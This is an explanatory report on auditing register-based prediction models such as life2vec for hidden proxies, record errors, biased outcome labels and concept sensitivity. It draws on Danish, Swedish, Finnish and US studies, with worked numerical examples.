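The main limit on all these results is that the data describe wards, not individuals. A larger error in wards with many Hindu residents does not mean that a model would make larger errors about Hindu people. The 2,481 rows also cover the same 34 places repeatedly, so they contain less evidence than 2,481 independent rows would. The study shows that deletion and standard corrections can fail on one city's data, but it cannot show how often they would fail in a model that scores people.

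### Recovering the deleted attribute with a second model

An auditor can test for proxies by removing the attribute from the inputs, training a second model to predict it from the others, and testing that model on people it has not seen. For a yes-or-no attribute such as foreign birth, an AUC near 0.5 means that the second model found little information about it, and an AUC near 1 means that deletion has hidden almost nothing. A numerical attribute such as income needs a different measure, such as the share of its variation that the model explains. *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (Pial et al., 2026) uses both measures to evaluate embeddings of the Dutch population on tasks including whether people identify as Turkish, scored by AUC, and taxable gross income, scored by the share of variation explained.

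*Statistical Challenges in Analyzing Migrant Backgrounds Among University Students* (Giammei, Terzera and Mecatti, 2025) describes a recovery of this kind, done for a different purpose. The University of Milano-Bicocca records its students' birthplace and citizenship, but not their parents' nationality. The researchers wanted to identify the Italian citizens born in Italy who had at least one parent with foreign nationality at birth. They knew the answer for 714 students from an online survey and its screening question.

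Their model used gender, course, employment, years enrolled and credits earned, plus whether the student's first name was common in Italy. Its AUC was 0.773. It found 60% of the students with a foreign parent, and 83% of those it flagged had one. The name was the most useful predictor, and it relied partly on data from outside the student records, because the researchers used a public list of Italian local politicians to judge how common each name was. A model that never sees names, such as life2vec, could not use this predictor.

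The 83% also depends on an unusual sample, in which 44% of students had a foreign parent. If only 10% had one and the error rates stayed the same, about 41% of the flagged students would actually have a foreign parent. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the better figure to apply to other groups, though the students chose to take part and may differ from those who did not.

A low AUC is not enough to clear a model, because it averages over everyone. In one of Sharma's simulations, a fifth of 10,000 records belong to a protected group. One value of a field occurs in only 1% of records, but about 92% of the people who have it belong to the group. The AUC for that field is 0.51, because the field reveals nothing about the other 99%. Auditors should therefore also look for small sets of people whose group membership the model can identify with confidence.

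Even weak proxies can produce large differences between groups, as a Dutch case shows. DUO, the national education agency, used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address to score students for the risk that they were wrongly receiving a grant for living away from home. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters without using data on their origin. They estimated how many in each cluster had a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

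| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |

About 19% of these students had a non-European background. By the odds calculation above, being in the first cluster multiplies the odds of such a background by only about 3. Students in that cluster were far more likely than other students to get a high-risk rating, even though most of them did not have a non-European background.

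A successful recovery test shows that the inputs contain the attribute, but not that the model uses it. A more direct test is to predict the attribute from the model's score or from its person-summaries. Another is to remove the suspected proxies and retrain, as Vabalas and colleagues did with pensions and geography in the FinRegistry model. However, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that such fields are often relevant to the decision in their own right, so removing them can discard useful information. For example, a municipality can be a proxy for origin and also reflect the distance to a hospital.

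### The case for deletion, and what it hides

Deleting an attribute does prevent explicit differential treatment. If a model has no field for birthplace, it cannot score two people with otherwise identical records differently because one of them was born abroad. Deletion is also easy to check, since anyone with the list of inputs can see whether the field is there. A proxy test requires data, a second model and a judgement about how accurately that model can predict the deleted attribute from the remaining fields before the result is unacceptable.

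Deleting an attribute offers less protection against someone who wants to discriminate. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes "masking", in which a company hides deliberate discrimination by selecting on a postcode, or on a combination of data that correlates with ethnicity. Ethnicity itself would not appear in the list of inputs.

The strongest objection is that deleting every copy of the attribute destroys the evidence an audit needs. Holstege and colleagues had no individual data on students' origin, so they estimated the shares in the table above from Statistics Netherlands figures for groups of students. As a result, they could not analyse precisely how origin, clusters and risk ratings were related. European data protection law limits the collection of data on ethnicity, so many auditors face the same problem.

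Deleting an attribute from the training data also rules out one way of correcting the weights. In the district example, a developer could train the model with s included, so that the weight on x stays at 0.02, and then score everyone using the average value of s. The gap in scores between foreign-born and native-born people would fall to 1 point, compared with 3.5 after simple deletion. The scores would understate the risk of foreign-born people by about 9 points, which might be acceptable when choosing whom to investigate but harmful when choosing whom to offer medical checks.

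Agencies can keep an attribute out of the scoring system without deleting it. Sharma's method uses group membership to find proxies and to train a correction for them, but not to score anyone. In a test on Californian survey data, the model predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, and the lowest education levels were a proxy for one racial category. Removing education reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Using a corrected version of the field instead recovered between 51% and 89% of that loss, depending on how strongly the correction suppressed the link with race.

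## Real social differences and errors in the records

Whether to remove an attribute's influence from a model depends partly on the source of that influence. A model may predict earlier deaths for people with low incomes because they do die earlier, or because the registers leave some people out or describe them wrongly. The model can fit its training data equally well in both cases, so researchers have to compare the records with outside evidence to tell these causes apart.

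### How much longer the well-off live

People in higher social positions tend to live longer, a pattern called the social gradient in mortality. The gradient is large even in Denmark, where the state funds health care. Bingley, Kreiner and Serena (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inequality in Longevity*, measured it for people born between 1942 and 1944. They used each person's education, income, occupation and wealth at age 38, plus men's scores on the IQ test that the army gives at about 18. They then tracked deaths from age 40 to 78. The two-year gap makes it less likely that a fatal illness had already reduced someone's income. After excluding people who had missing data or left Denmark, they had 89,927 men and 101,466 women.

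The researchers turned these facts into 798 variables, most of them yes-or-no entries for a qualification or job code, and fitted boosted trees to 60% of the people. Like the life2vec team, they trained on data in which deaths were as common as survivals, but they rescaled the predictions to match real death rates. Many people were still alive at 78, so the researchers extended the predicted death rates to later ages with a Gompertz curve, in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age. They ranked the other 40% of people by predicted life expectancy. The table shows the expected age at death for someone who has reached 40, at the bottom and top of each ranking.

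| Information used | Men | Gap (years) | Women | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | 65 to 89 | 24 | 74 to 97 | 23 |
| Occupation | 67 to 86 | 19 | 83 to 92 | 9 |
| Income | 68 to 85 | 17 | 80 to 88 | 8 |
| Wealth | 69 to 86 | 17 | 80 to 92 | 12 |
| Education | 78 to 87 | 9 | 83 to 92 | 9 |
| IQ score | 76 to 85 | 9 | No data | No data |

The 24-year gap is between the two extremes of the ranking. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the gap is 13 years for men and 11 for women. The gradient also doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because 34% of men at the bottom of the ranking survived to age 78, compared with 78% of men at the top.

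A single indicator of social position understates the social gradient in lifespan because it misclassifies some people. Suppose half of a population is poor and lives to 70, and the other half is rich and lives to 80. If an indicator misclassifies one person in five, the group labelled rich lives to 78 on average and the group labelled poor to 72, so the 10-year gap shrinks to 6. If a second indicator is wrong equally often but independently of the first, 94% of the people whom both classify as rich really are rich, and the gap between them and the people whom both classify as poor is 8.8 years.

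Bingley and colleagues state the general rule in terms of variance. Let S be a person's true social position, h(S) the expected length of life at that position, and x the recorded indicators. Then

Var(h(S)) = Var(E[h(S) | x]) + E[Var(h(S) | x)]

The first term on the right is the inequality that the indicators reveal. The second is the inequality that remains among people with identical records. An extra indicator moves variance from the second term to the first if it adds information about S. In the Danish data, education separates people well at the top of the distribution but poorly at the bottom, and income does the opposite.

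The rule assumes that the indicators predict length of life only through social position. A well-paid but dangerous job would violate this assumption, and the trees would rank people who do it too low. To test for this, the researchers rebuilt the ranking using the income of people's children as the outcome instead of survival. The two rankings were very similar, so dangerous jobs probably have little effect on the ranking.

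The researchers left out one indicator at a time, and these results may be the most useful for anyone auditing a model. All five indicators together account for 11.8% of the variance in men's age at death. Occupation alone accounts for 5.4%, but removing it lowers the total only to 11.4%, because the other four act as proxies for it. Removing wealth lowers the total to 8.4%, because the other four are weaker proxies for it. life2vec has no field for wealth, so its income and job tokens probably stand in for some of it.

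The 11.8% also means that most of the variation in men's length of life is between men of the same social rank, so although the gradient is well established for groups, it is a poor predictor of how long any one man lives.

Bingley and colleagues do not claim that low income or little education causes early death. Poor health in youth could both lower a person's earnings and shorten their life. When they excluded people already receiving disability benefits at 38, social position explained a somewhat smaller share of the variance. A model can use income to predict death accurately even if a pay rise would not lengthen anyone's life.

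### Why foreign birth often goes with a longer life

Jang, van Lenthe and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in life expectancy within and between native-born and foreign-born populations*, found that immigrants tend to live longer than natives. One might expect a mortality model to give immigrants higher risks, because they tend to have a lower social position in rich countries. The study used registers and censuses from ten European countries for 2010 to 2019 to estimate how many years a 35-year-old can expect to live before turning 80. The table shows the difference in years between foreign-born and native-born people, with a plus sign where the foreign-born live longer.

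| Country | Men, all foreign-born | Men born elsewhere in Europe | Men born outside Europe | Women, all foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Finland | +1.3 | No data | No data | +0.3 |
| Sweden | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Ten-country average | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The usual explanation is health selection, meaning that people need to be fairly healthy to move abroad, so migrants are healthier than average when they arrive. Consistent with this, migrants' advantage is largest among people with little education, averaging 1.6 years for men, and shrinks or disappears among graduates.

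Origin and social position can therefore push a prediction in opposite directions. Among men in Austria, the foreign-born have lower death rates than natives with the same education, which gives them an advantage of about 1.2 years of life expectancy. They are also more likely to have little education, which reduces the advantage by 0.8 years, to 0.4. A model that included education but not birthplace would tend to overestimate the risk of low-educated immigrants, because it would apply the effect that low education has on natives. Deleting origin in this case would make these immigrants' scores less accurate, and a life insurer that used the scores would overcharge them.

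Errors in the records may explain part of this pattern. Denmark, Sweden and Austria take education levels from official certificates, which may be missing for people who studied abroad. A foreign graduate can therefore be recorded as low-educated, which would make low-educated immigrants as a group look healthier than they are.

### People the records leave out

Savcisens and colleagues required twelve labour records in 2015, meaning twelve payments of taxable income, such as wages, pensions or student grants. Someone who lived on savings or a spouse's earnings could fail this test, as could someone who moved to Denmark that autumn and received only three payslips. The researchers also dropped anyone whose recorded sex or birth date had changed, which removed clerical errors but presumably also people who had legally changed sex. They neither trained nor tested life2vec on the people they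 left out, so its measured accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would score them.

Danish and Swedish statistical databases omit residents who have no personal identity number, according to *Using population registers for migration and integration research*.

These omissions matter most when the missing people differ in health from the rest. About 15% of the men in the Danish longevity study had no IQ score, partly because the army exempted men with conditions such as epilepsy. Bingley and colleagues reran their analysis without IQ scores to include these men and got very similar results. The life2vec team could similarly compare the death rate of the people they excluded with that of the people they kept.

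### People who leave and seem never to die

As the Swedish example showed earlier, someone who emigrates without reporting it can seem to go on living indefinitely. Suppose a share a of a registered group has left in this way. Then

apparent death rate = (1 − a) × true death rate

In Sweden, the share of registered migrants who no longer lived there rose from 2% to 5% between 1990 and 2012, according to *Immigration, mortality, and national life expectancy in the Nordic region, 1990–2019*. If 5% of registered migrants are absent and their deaths go unrecorded, a true death rate of 1% would appear as 0.95%, a small error. But young adults move most, and correcting for unrecorded departures made migrants' death rates at those ages 1.2 to 1.5 times as high. For absence alone to explain that difference, between a sixth and a third of registered migrants of those ages would have had to be absent.

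For the FinRegistry model, Vabalas and colleagues excluded 174,948 people with a recorded emigration. They also excluded 62,022 who had never used health care, bought prescription drugs or appeared in a socioeconomic register, because these people were probably living abroad. The second exclusion removes people who left before making any contact with Finnish services. But someone who worked in Helsinki for two years and then moved to Germany without reporting it would have payroll records and would stay in the data as an apparent survivor.

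*A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for estimating who is really in Sweden. The study covers 721,854 people who first moved there as adults between 2003 and 2016. The model assumes that each person is present, abroad or dead in each year, but that this true state is not observed directly. The probability of moving between states depends on sex, age, birth region and time since arrival. The model also includes the probability that someone who is present appears in each of ten registers, which cover events such as employment, study, moving house and having a child. It then uses each person's pattern of appearances to infer their most probable sequence of states.

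The family income register needs special treatment because a person can appear in it without being in Sweden. It lists everyone in a household where somebody has an income, so a man who has returned to Poland still appears in it if his wife works in Stockholm. Among people who appeared only in this register for one year, the model estimates that 70% of women and 61% of men were really in Sweden. By the third consecutive year, the figure was close to zero for both.

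The simplest alternative, assuming that anyone without a record in a given year has left, makes the opposite mistake. Using an earlier version of the Swedish model, Santos and colleagues found that recent arrivals who disappeared from the registers for a single year and then reappeared had a more than 75% probability of having been in the country all along. Deleting such people removes survivors from the data, which makes the group's death rate look too high. A better approach for a mortality model would be to weight each person by the probability that they were present, though Brown and colleagues' method is slow. They split their data into 20 parts, and each took five to six days to process.

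To account for people who left after the cut-off date, Savcisens and colleagues trained their model with recorded deaths as certain and everyone else, including survivors and people who had left, as unlabelled. This keeps training from counting someone who disappeared as a definite survivor. It helps less with a group whose deaths are especially likely to go unrecorded. This is a particular concern in Denmark, which does not record its residents' deaths abroad, except in Greenland and the Faroe Islands.

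Wallace and Wilson (2022), in *Age variations and population over-coverage*, used Swedish registers for 2010 to 2015 to test whether unrecorded departures explain the whole foreign-born mortality advantage. A large advantage remained after they adjusted for these departures, although it was greatest in early adulthood, when unrecorded departures were also most common. In a summary of the work, *International migrants in Sweden, over-coverage, and mortality*, they point to people born in the Middle East as the best evidence that the advantage is real, because this group has a clear advantage but relatively few unrecorded departures.

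An Italian study supports them with a different method, counting deaths in immigrants' countries of origin instead of estimating who had left. According to *Salmon bias effect as hypothesis of the lower mortality rates among immigrants*, including these deaths raised immigrants' age-standardised death rate by 23.7%, but the rate was still below that of Italians. Immigrants' mortality advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than uncorrected registers suggest.

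### Categories that are too broad

The Swedish figures above show how a model with only two values for origin, such as life2vec, can miss differences among immigrants. Between ages 35 and 80, foreign-born men in Sweden live an average of 0.1 years less than natives. That average combines a disadvantage of 0.6 years for men born elsewhere in Europe with an advantage of 0.6 years for men born outside Europe. If someone trained a similar model on men in Sweden, the "international" token would barely change the predictions, and an auditor could conclude that the model did not depend on origin. But the model would underestimate the risk of death for the first group and overestimate it for the second.

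Even the category "born elsewhere in Europe" covers very different people. Wallace and Wilson found higher mortality than natives at almost every age among Finns in Sweden, many of whom came as manual workers. Migrants from Central and Eastern Europe had lower mortality than natives as young adults but much higher mortality when older. One likely reason for the Finns' shorter lives is that smoking and drinking are more common in Finland, according to *Do migrants always live longer than natives?*.

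Other fields lose detail too. life2vec reduces about 69,000 disease codes to 704 categories, and it replaces tokens that are too rare for its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. The model then can't distinguish people whose records differ only in which rare tokens they contain.

Finer categories make estimates less certain, because small groups have few deaths. Jang and colleagues estimated that men in Estonia who were born outside Europe live 5.6 years longer between the ages of 35 and 80 than natives do, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 6.8 years. They left this group out of their analysis by education because the numbers were too small. A model with a separate token for every country would learn many such uncertain figures, and an auditor would struggle to tell which ones reflected real differences.

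Registers can also leave it unclear which person a fact belongs to. In the years that Bingley and colleagues studied, Danish records put a married couple's combined wealth under the husband's name, so the researchers divided it equally between the spouses. A model trained on the original field would have treated married women as having no wealth.

### Outcome labels that record attention

The outcome label is also a record, and some labels, such as death, are more reliable than others. The two Finnish registers that record deaths agree 99.83% of the time for the period after 1 January 2018. Many other outcomes enter a register only if a doctor, caseworker or inspector looks for them. The diagnoses in life2vec come only from hospitals, so someone whose family doctor treats their diabetes has no diabetes token unless a hospital also records it.

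An American case shows how a label like this can create a bias between groups. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that provided extra help from nurses. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

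The scores were well calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system had spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, and the algorithm treated lower spending as better health. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

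The developer, Optum, confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Optum and the researchers tested a new label that combined cost with a measure of health. With this label, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

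The error came from using cost as a substitute for need. The cost records were accurate, and deleting race had not helped. The researchers found the error because they also had diagnoses and test results.

Vabalas and colleagues, who used Finnish data, note that disadvantaged people may have less contact with health care and so have gaps and errors in their records. They found that people over 65 with low and high pensions had similar numbers of medical records after adjusting for age and sex. This would suggest equally complete records if both groups were equally healthy, but if people with low pensions are sicker, it would mean that doctors recorded less for each illness. Comparing the records with an independent measure of health, such as a medical examination of a random sample, would show which is the case.

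### A feedback loop with equal fraud rates

Labels that depend on whom an agency checks do more damage when the agency uses the model to choose whom to check next. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, A and B, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The agency can check 3,000 people a year. By habit it checks 20% of group A and 10% of group B, choosing people at random within each group, and it detects fraud in everyone it checks who has committed it.

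In the first year the agency finds 100 frauds in group A and 50 in group B. If it trains a model on these labels and counts everyone it did not check as honest, the model will estimate a fraud rate of 1% in group A and 0.5% in group B. Both estimates are far below the true rate of 5%, and group A appears twice as fraudulent as group B.

If the agency then divides its checks in proportion to the predicted rates, it will again make 2,000 checks in group A and 1,000 in group B. It will find the same numbers, and the original habit will continue indefinitely with a model to justify it. If it instead moves 500 checks a year towards the group with the higher predicted rate, the gap widens until it stops checking group B altogether:

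| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Frauds found in A | Frauds found in B | Honest people checked in A | Honest people checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 1,900 | 950 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 500 | 125 | 25 | 2,375 | 475 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 2,850 | 0 |

The agency finds 150 frauds every year, so its total does not reveal a problem. The model would also do well when tested against the new labels, because it predicts more fraud in group A and the agency finds more there. By the third year, the agency investigates 2,850 honest people in group A and has no chance of detecting the 500 fraudsters in group B.

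The agency could discover the mistake in the first two years by dividing the frauds found by the number of checks instead of the number of claimants. In year 1 that gives 100 out of 2,000 and 50 out of 1,000, or 5% for both groups. By year 3 group B has no checks, so its rate cannot be calculated. The comparison also works only if the agency chooses whom to check at random. If caseworkers checked people in group B only after a strong tip-off, they would find fraud in a higher share of checks there, even if the two groups were equally honest.

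To keep the comparison possible, the agency would have to reserve some checks for people chosen at random. A sample of 200 people per group would be too small, because with a true rate of 5% the estimate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 1,000 people per group, the range narrows to between about 3.6% and 6.4%, but this would take up two-thirds of a year's checks. In this example, random checks would not reduce the number of frauds found, since the agency would find 150 however it divided its 3,000 checks between the groups. An agency whose model really could pick out fraudsters would catch fewer of them with random checks, so it would have a reason to skip those checks.

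## Testing sensitivity to a concept: the life2vec audit

Outside evidence can help explain why a pattern is in the records, but it can't show whether a trained model relies on that pattern. This is hard to check in life2vec because none of the 280 numbers in a person-summary simply stands for income or occupation. Savcisens and colleagues therefore looked for directions in the space of summaries. If managers' summaries tend to lie on one side of the space and everyone else's on the other, the direction toward the managers' side is a "manager" direction. A researcher can then test whether moving a summary along it raises or lowers the predicted risk of death.

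Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for image-recognition networks in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, they collected pictures of striped things and found the direction in the network's internal activations that separated them from random pictures. They then measured whether moving a picture's activations slightly in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". The network needs no label for stripes, because the user defines the concept by choosing examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to bias, with the example of whether the concept "woman" affects a prediction that a picture shows a doctor.

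### From a trait to a direction

Savcisens and colleagues followed these steps for each trait:

1. Draw 10,000 people at random from the test set and compute their person-summaries. For each summary x, calculate the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the model's output f changes as each of the 280 numbers increases.
2. Draw 3,000 people who have the trait and 5,000 who don't from the validation set, and compute their summaries too.
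3. Fit a logistic regression that uses the summaries to predict who has the trait.
4. Refit it 1,000 times, each time on a new sample drawn with replacement from the same 8,000 people.
5. For each fit, take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.
6. Combine every gradient with every direction to see how the output responds.
7. Repeat the procedure with a "random concept", for which both groups are random draws from the population.

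The logistic regression gives each of the 280 numbers a weight. If w is the list of weights and b a constant, the boundary consists of the points where w · x + b = 0. The direction perpendicular to it is v = w / ‖w‖, which is the list of weights rescaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the output for a person with summary x is then

S(x) = ∇f(x) · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g₂₈₀v₂₈₀

where g₁ to g₂₈₀ are the entries of the gradient. With only two numbers in the summary, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give S = 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. A step of length 0.01 towards the trait would raise the output by about 0.0018.

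The method defines the direction with one part of the data and tests predictions on another, so the same individuals can't drive both. But it assumes that a flat boundary can separate people with the trait from people without it. *Detecting Concepts* describes the classifier as a logistic regression or a support vector machine, both of which draw such a boundary. One check is the classifier's accuracy on people it has not seen. Guessing that nobody has the trait would be right for 62.5% of the 8,000 people, so a useful classifier should do clearly better. The published tables of life2vec's scores don't include this accuracy, so readers can't tell how well the summaries separate managers from other people.

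### Shares or averages

The two accounts of the last step differ. Kim and colleagues count signs:

TCAV score = (number of people with S(x) > 0) / (number of people)

A score of 1 means a step towards the trait raises the output for everyone, and a score of 0 means it lowers the output for everyone. The life2vec supplement instead defines the score as the average of the dot products, the values of S. The two definitions can give conflicting results. Suppose a step raises the output by 0.1 for four people and lowers it by 1.0 for a fifth. The share of people whose output rises is 0.8, which suggests the trait raises the output, but the average is −0.12.

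The Methods section of the published article refers to both the original procedure and the supplement, so it does not settle whether the scores are shares or average dot products. The results suggest that they are shares. All 16 published medians lie between 0 and 1, whereas an average of dot products could take any value and would usually be negative for a trait that lowers the output. The medians for being male are 0.999 for death and 0.001 for survival, as expected for shares if being male raised one output and lowered the other for nearly everyone.

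This also affects how to read a score near zero. Because the score is a share, a value near zero indicates the opposite of a value near one, as Savcisens and colleagues correctly wrote in their June 2023 preprint. In the article, they instead write that values near zero indicate "no effect on an outcome".

It is less clear what the shares count. The procedure produces 1,000 directions, but the tables report Wilcoxon signed-rank statistics for 10,000 pairs of scores. With 1,000 pairs, this test can't produce a z score above about 27, and the published ones reach 87, the maximum for 10,000. Each score may therefore be the share of directions that raise one sampled person's output. Whether each score belongs to a direction or a person, it measures how often the output rises but ignores by how much.

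The life2vec team also departed from the original method by sampling people at random, whereas Kim and colleagues test only members of the class in question, such as pictures of zebras. The scores for "deceased" therefore mostly concern people who survived.

### Comparing each score with the random one

The table gives the published medians for the model's two outputs, "deceased" and "alive". The spread is the square root of the published midvariance (a version of the variance less affected by extreme values) and shows roughly how far individual scores lie from the median.

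| Concept | Deceased | Spread | Alive | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.999 | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Machine operators | 0.955 | 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.03 |
| Skilled workers | 0.946 | 0.02 | 0.171 | 0.06 |
| Mental or behavioural diagnosis | 0.620 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.46 |
| Infectious or parasitic diagnosis | 0.499 | 0.15 | 0.328 | 0.16 |
| High income | 0.407 | 0.10 | 0.838 | 0.08 |
| Managerial position | 0.320 | 0.09 | 0.795 | 0.08 |
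| Random | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.567 | 0.36 |

The random concept's median scores are a better baseline than 0.5. A direction with no systematic effect should raise the output about as often as it lowers it, which would give a score near 0.5, but the random concept's medians are 0.375 for "deceased" and 0.567 for "alive". A score of 0.5 is therefore above the random median for "deceased" and below it for "alive".

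The machine operator concept passes this comparison by a wide margin. Its score is 0.955 against 0.375 for death and 0.128 against 0.567 for survival, and both results indicate that a step in this direction raises the predicted risk. The same is true of skilled workers and, most strongly, of being male.

The results for high income and managerial jobs are less clear. Their scores for survival, 0.838 and 0.795, are well above the random 0.567. For death, however, the median for high income is slightly above the random one, and the median for managers is only 0.055 below it. The random scores also vary so much that values between about 0.2 and 0.9 are unremarkable for "alive", and both traits fall within that range. The range is based on the square root of the published midvariance of 0.128, which is a better guide than the midvariance itself because a variance is in squared units. Using 0.128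 as the distance from the median would narrow the range to between 0.44 and 0.69, and both traits would fall outside it.

The formal test is more favourable to the claim about income. It compares the concept's scores with the random ones in pairs and gives more weight to larger differences. On a scale from −87 to 87, high income has a z score of 69 for survival and managers 64. For death, the z scores are −23 and −42, which also indicate lower risk. Both directions therefore seem to lean towards survival, but the evidence is weaker than for manual workers.

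The p-values are much less informative. The test is one-sided and detects only whether a concept's scores are higher than the random ones, so a p-value of 1 can mean a strong effect in the other direction, as it does for men and survival. With 10,000 pairs, even modest differences produce p-values of practically zero. Infectious diagnoses have such a p-value for death, although their median score of 0.499 means the output rose about as often as it fell.

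The charts for the two outputs are almost mirror images, although they come from different datasets. Savcisens and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, and it does make a sampling fluke less likely. But the model learns to raise one output when it lowers the other, so its two charts would tend to mirror each other even if every direction represented something other than its label.

### When a direction carries a second trait

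Most machine operators are men, and men die earlier than women. A classifier trained to separate machine operators from everyone else can use any difference between the two groups, including sex.

For example, suppose again that a summary has only two numbers, the first reflecting sex and the second the job. Suppose the fitted direction for machine operators is (0.6, 0.8), and that the model's output for death rises with the first number and does not depend on the second, so that every gradient is (1, 0). Then S = 0.6 for everyone, and machine operators get the maximum score of 1 even though the job has no effect on the prediction.

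This could not happen if the second number identified machine operators perfectly, because the classifier would not need the first. But life2vec's person-summaries are made for predicting death. Fine-tuning does not reward keeping a person's occupation in them unless it helps with that prediction, so the classifier may have to use whatever related information remains. In the extreme case, a summary would contain only the person's predicted risk. Every trait more common among high-risk people would then score 1 for death, and an auditor would learn no more from the test than from comparing the two groups' average predictions.

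Kim and colleagues found signs of such associations in images. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" direction, the top three showed women wearing neckties. They point out that related concepts often have overlapping directions and suggest replacing the random comparison group with a second concept. An auditor of life2vec could likewise train a classifier to separate male machine operators from male office workers of the same age. Sex and age could not then help the classifier, so a score that stayed high would be better evidence that the model responds to the job or to something closely tied to it, such as income.

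The choice of comparison group therefore determines what question the test answers. Comparing machine operators with everyone else shows whether the model's risk estimates tend to be higher or lower for the job and everything that goes with it, taken together. This may be enough for someone who wants to know whether manual workers get higher risk estimates, but it can't show that the job code itself is responsible. The tests that removed parts of the records couldn't show that either.

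### No unit of risk, and no cause

The score would be 1 whether a step towards a trait raised the output by 0.001 or by 10 for everyone. So a score of 0.999 for men and 0.955 for machine operators doesn't mean that sex matters more than the job. The scores can't be added up, compared as effect sizes or turned into years of life.

Kim and colleagues note that a researcher could use a measure that takes size into account. This would require the average sensitivity and the distance between the two groups along the direction. Suppose the average sensitivity of the death output is 0.1, people with and without the trait are 2 units apart, and the survival output doesn't change. In a standard network, the log-odds of death would then rise by about 0.2, multiplying the odds by 1.22 and raising a 2% risk to about 2.4%. This would be a rough extrapolation, because S describes only a very small step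 and the response may flatten or reverse further out. But it would let a researcher judge whether a dependence is large enough to matter.

At most, the test would show how the model's prediction changes when a researcher moves a person's summary towards the managers' side, not how a promotion would affect that person's risk of death. A real promotion would change many of a person's records at once, and moving a summary by a fixed amount can produce a combination of numbers that no real person's record would produce. The life2vec team present such results as a source of hypotheses and suggest combining the model's output with methods designed to find causes.

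### Scores that flip near zero

Counting signs has a weakness that more data doesn't always fix. The fitted direction is an estimate, so the measured sensitivity for each person varies around its true value s, with a standard deviation of about σ/√N if the direction comes from N people. If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability that the measured value is positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(s√N / σ)

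where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose s = 0.01 and σ = 1. The probability is 54% with 100 people and 84% with 10,000, so the sign settles as the sample grows. But if s = 0, it is 50% for every sample size. The estimate of S gets closer to zero, yet its sign remains a coin toss.

This hardly matters for a single person. But if most people's gradients point in a similar direction, their signs flip together, and repeating the analysis can move the group's score from near 0 to near 1. This is probably one reason the random scores vary so much. The scores for mental diagnoses and survival may have a similar problem, because their standard deviation of 0.46 is close to 0.5, the largest a share can have.

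One fix is to replace each yes-or-no vote with a value between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a strongly positive sensitivity, about 0.5 for one near zero, and close to 0 for a strongly negative one. The score then changes little when a tiny sensitivity changes sign, but someone has to choose how steeply the value changes with sensitivity. Another fix is to average the scores from many separate runs, each with a moderate number of people.

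As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random examples and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The 1,000 refits for life2vec serve a similar purpose, but they all resample the same 8,000 people, and each sample, drawn with replacement, contains about 63% of them. The refits can show how much the direction depends on who is resampled, but an unrepresentative draw of those 8,000 would affect every refit. For example, if the two random groups used for the random concept happen to differ in some way related to health, every refit will tend to find the same accidental difference. Drawing many separate pairs of random groups would give a better baseline.

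A further check would be to repeat the whole test on a second copy of life2vec, trained from a different starting point. The published concept scores are for one model, and the team compared several copies only by the layout of their tokens.

### Explaining one person's prediction

TCAV describes the model's behaviour over many people. To examine a single prediction, Savcisens and colleagues used saliency scores, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a small change in one token of a person's record. Their formula is

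saliency(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ ‖ (∂f/∂xᵢ) xᵢ + e ‖

where xᵢ is the token's embedding, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to it, e is a little random noise and the average runs over n noisy repetitions. The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers.

The published example is the record discussed earlier, in which sick leave raised the estimated probability of death and a manufacturing code lowered it. The person survived the four years, and the model gave them a score of 0.23. An outpatient visit also lowered the score, perhaps because people who need only an outpatient visit tend to be less ill than those who are admitted.

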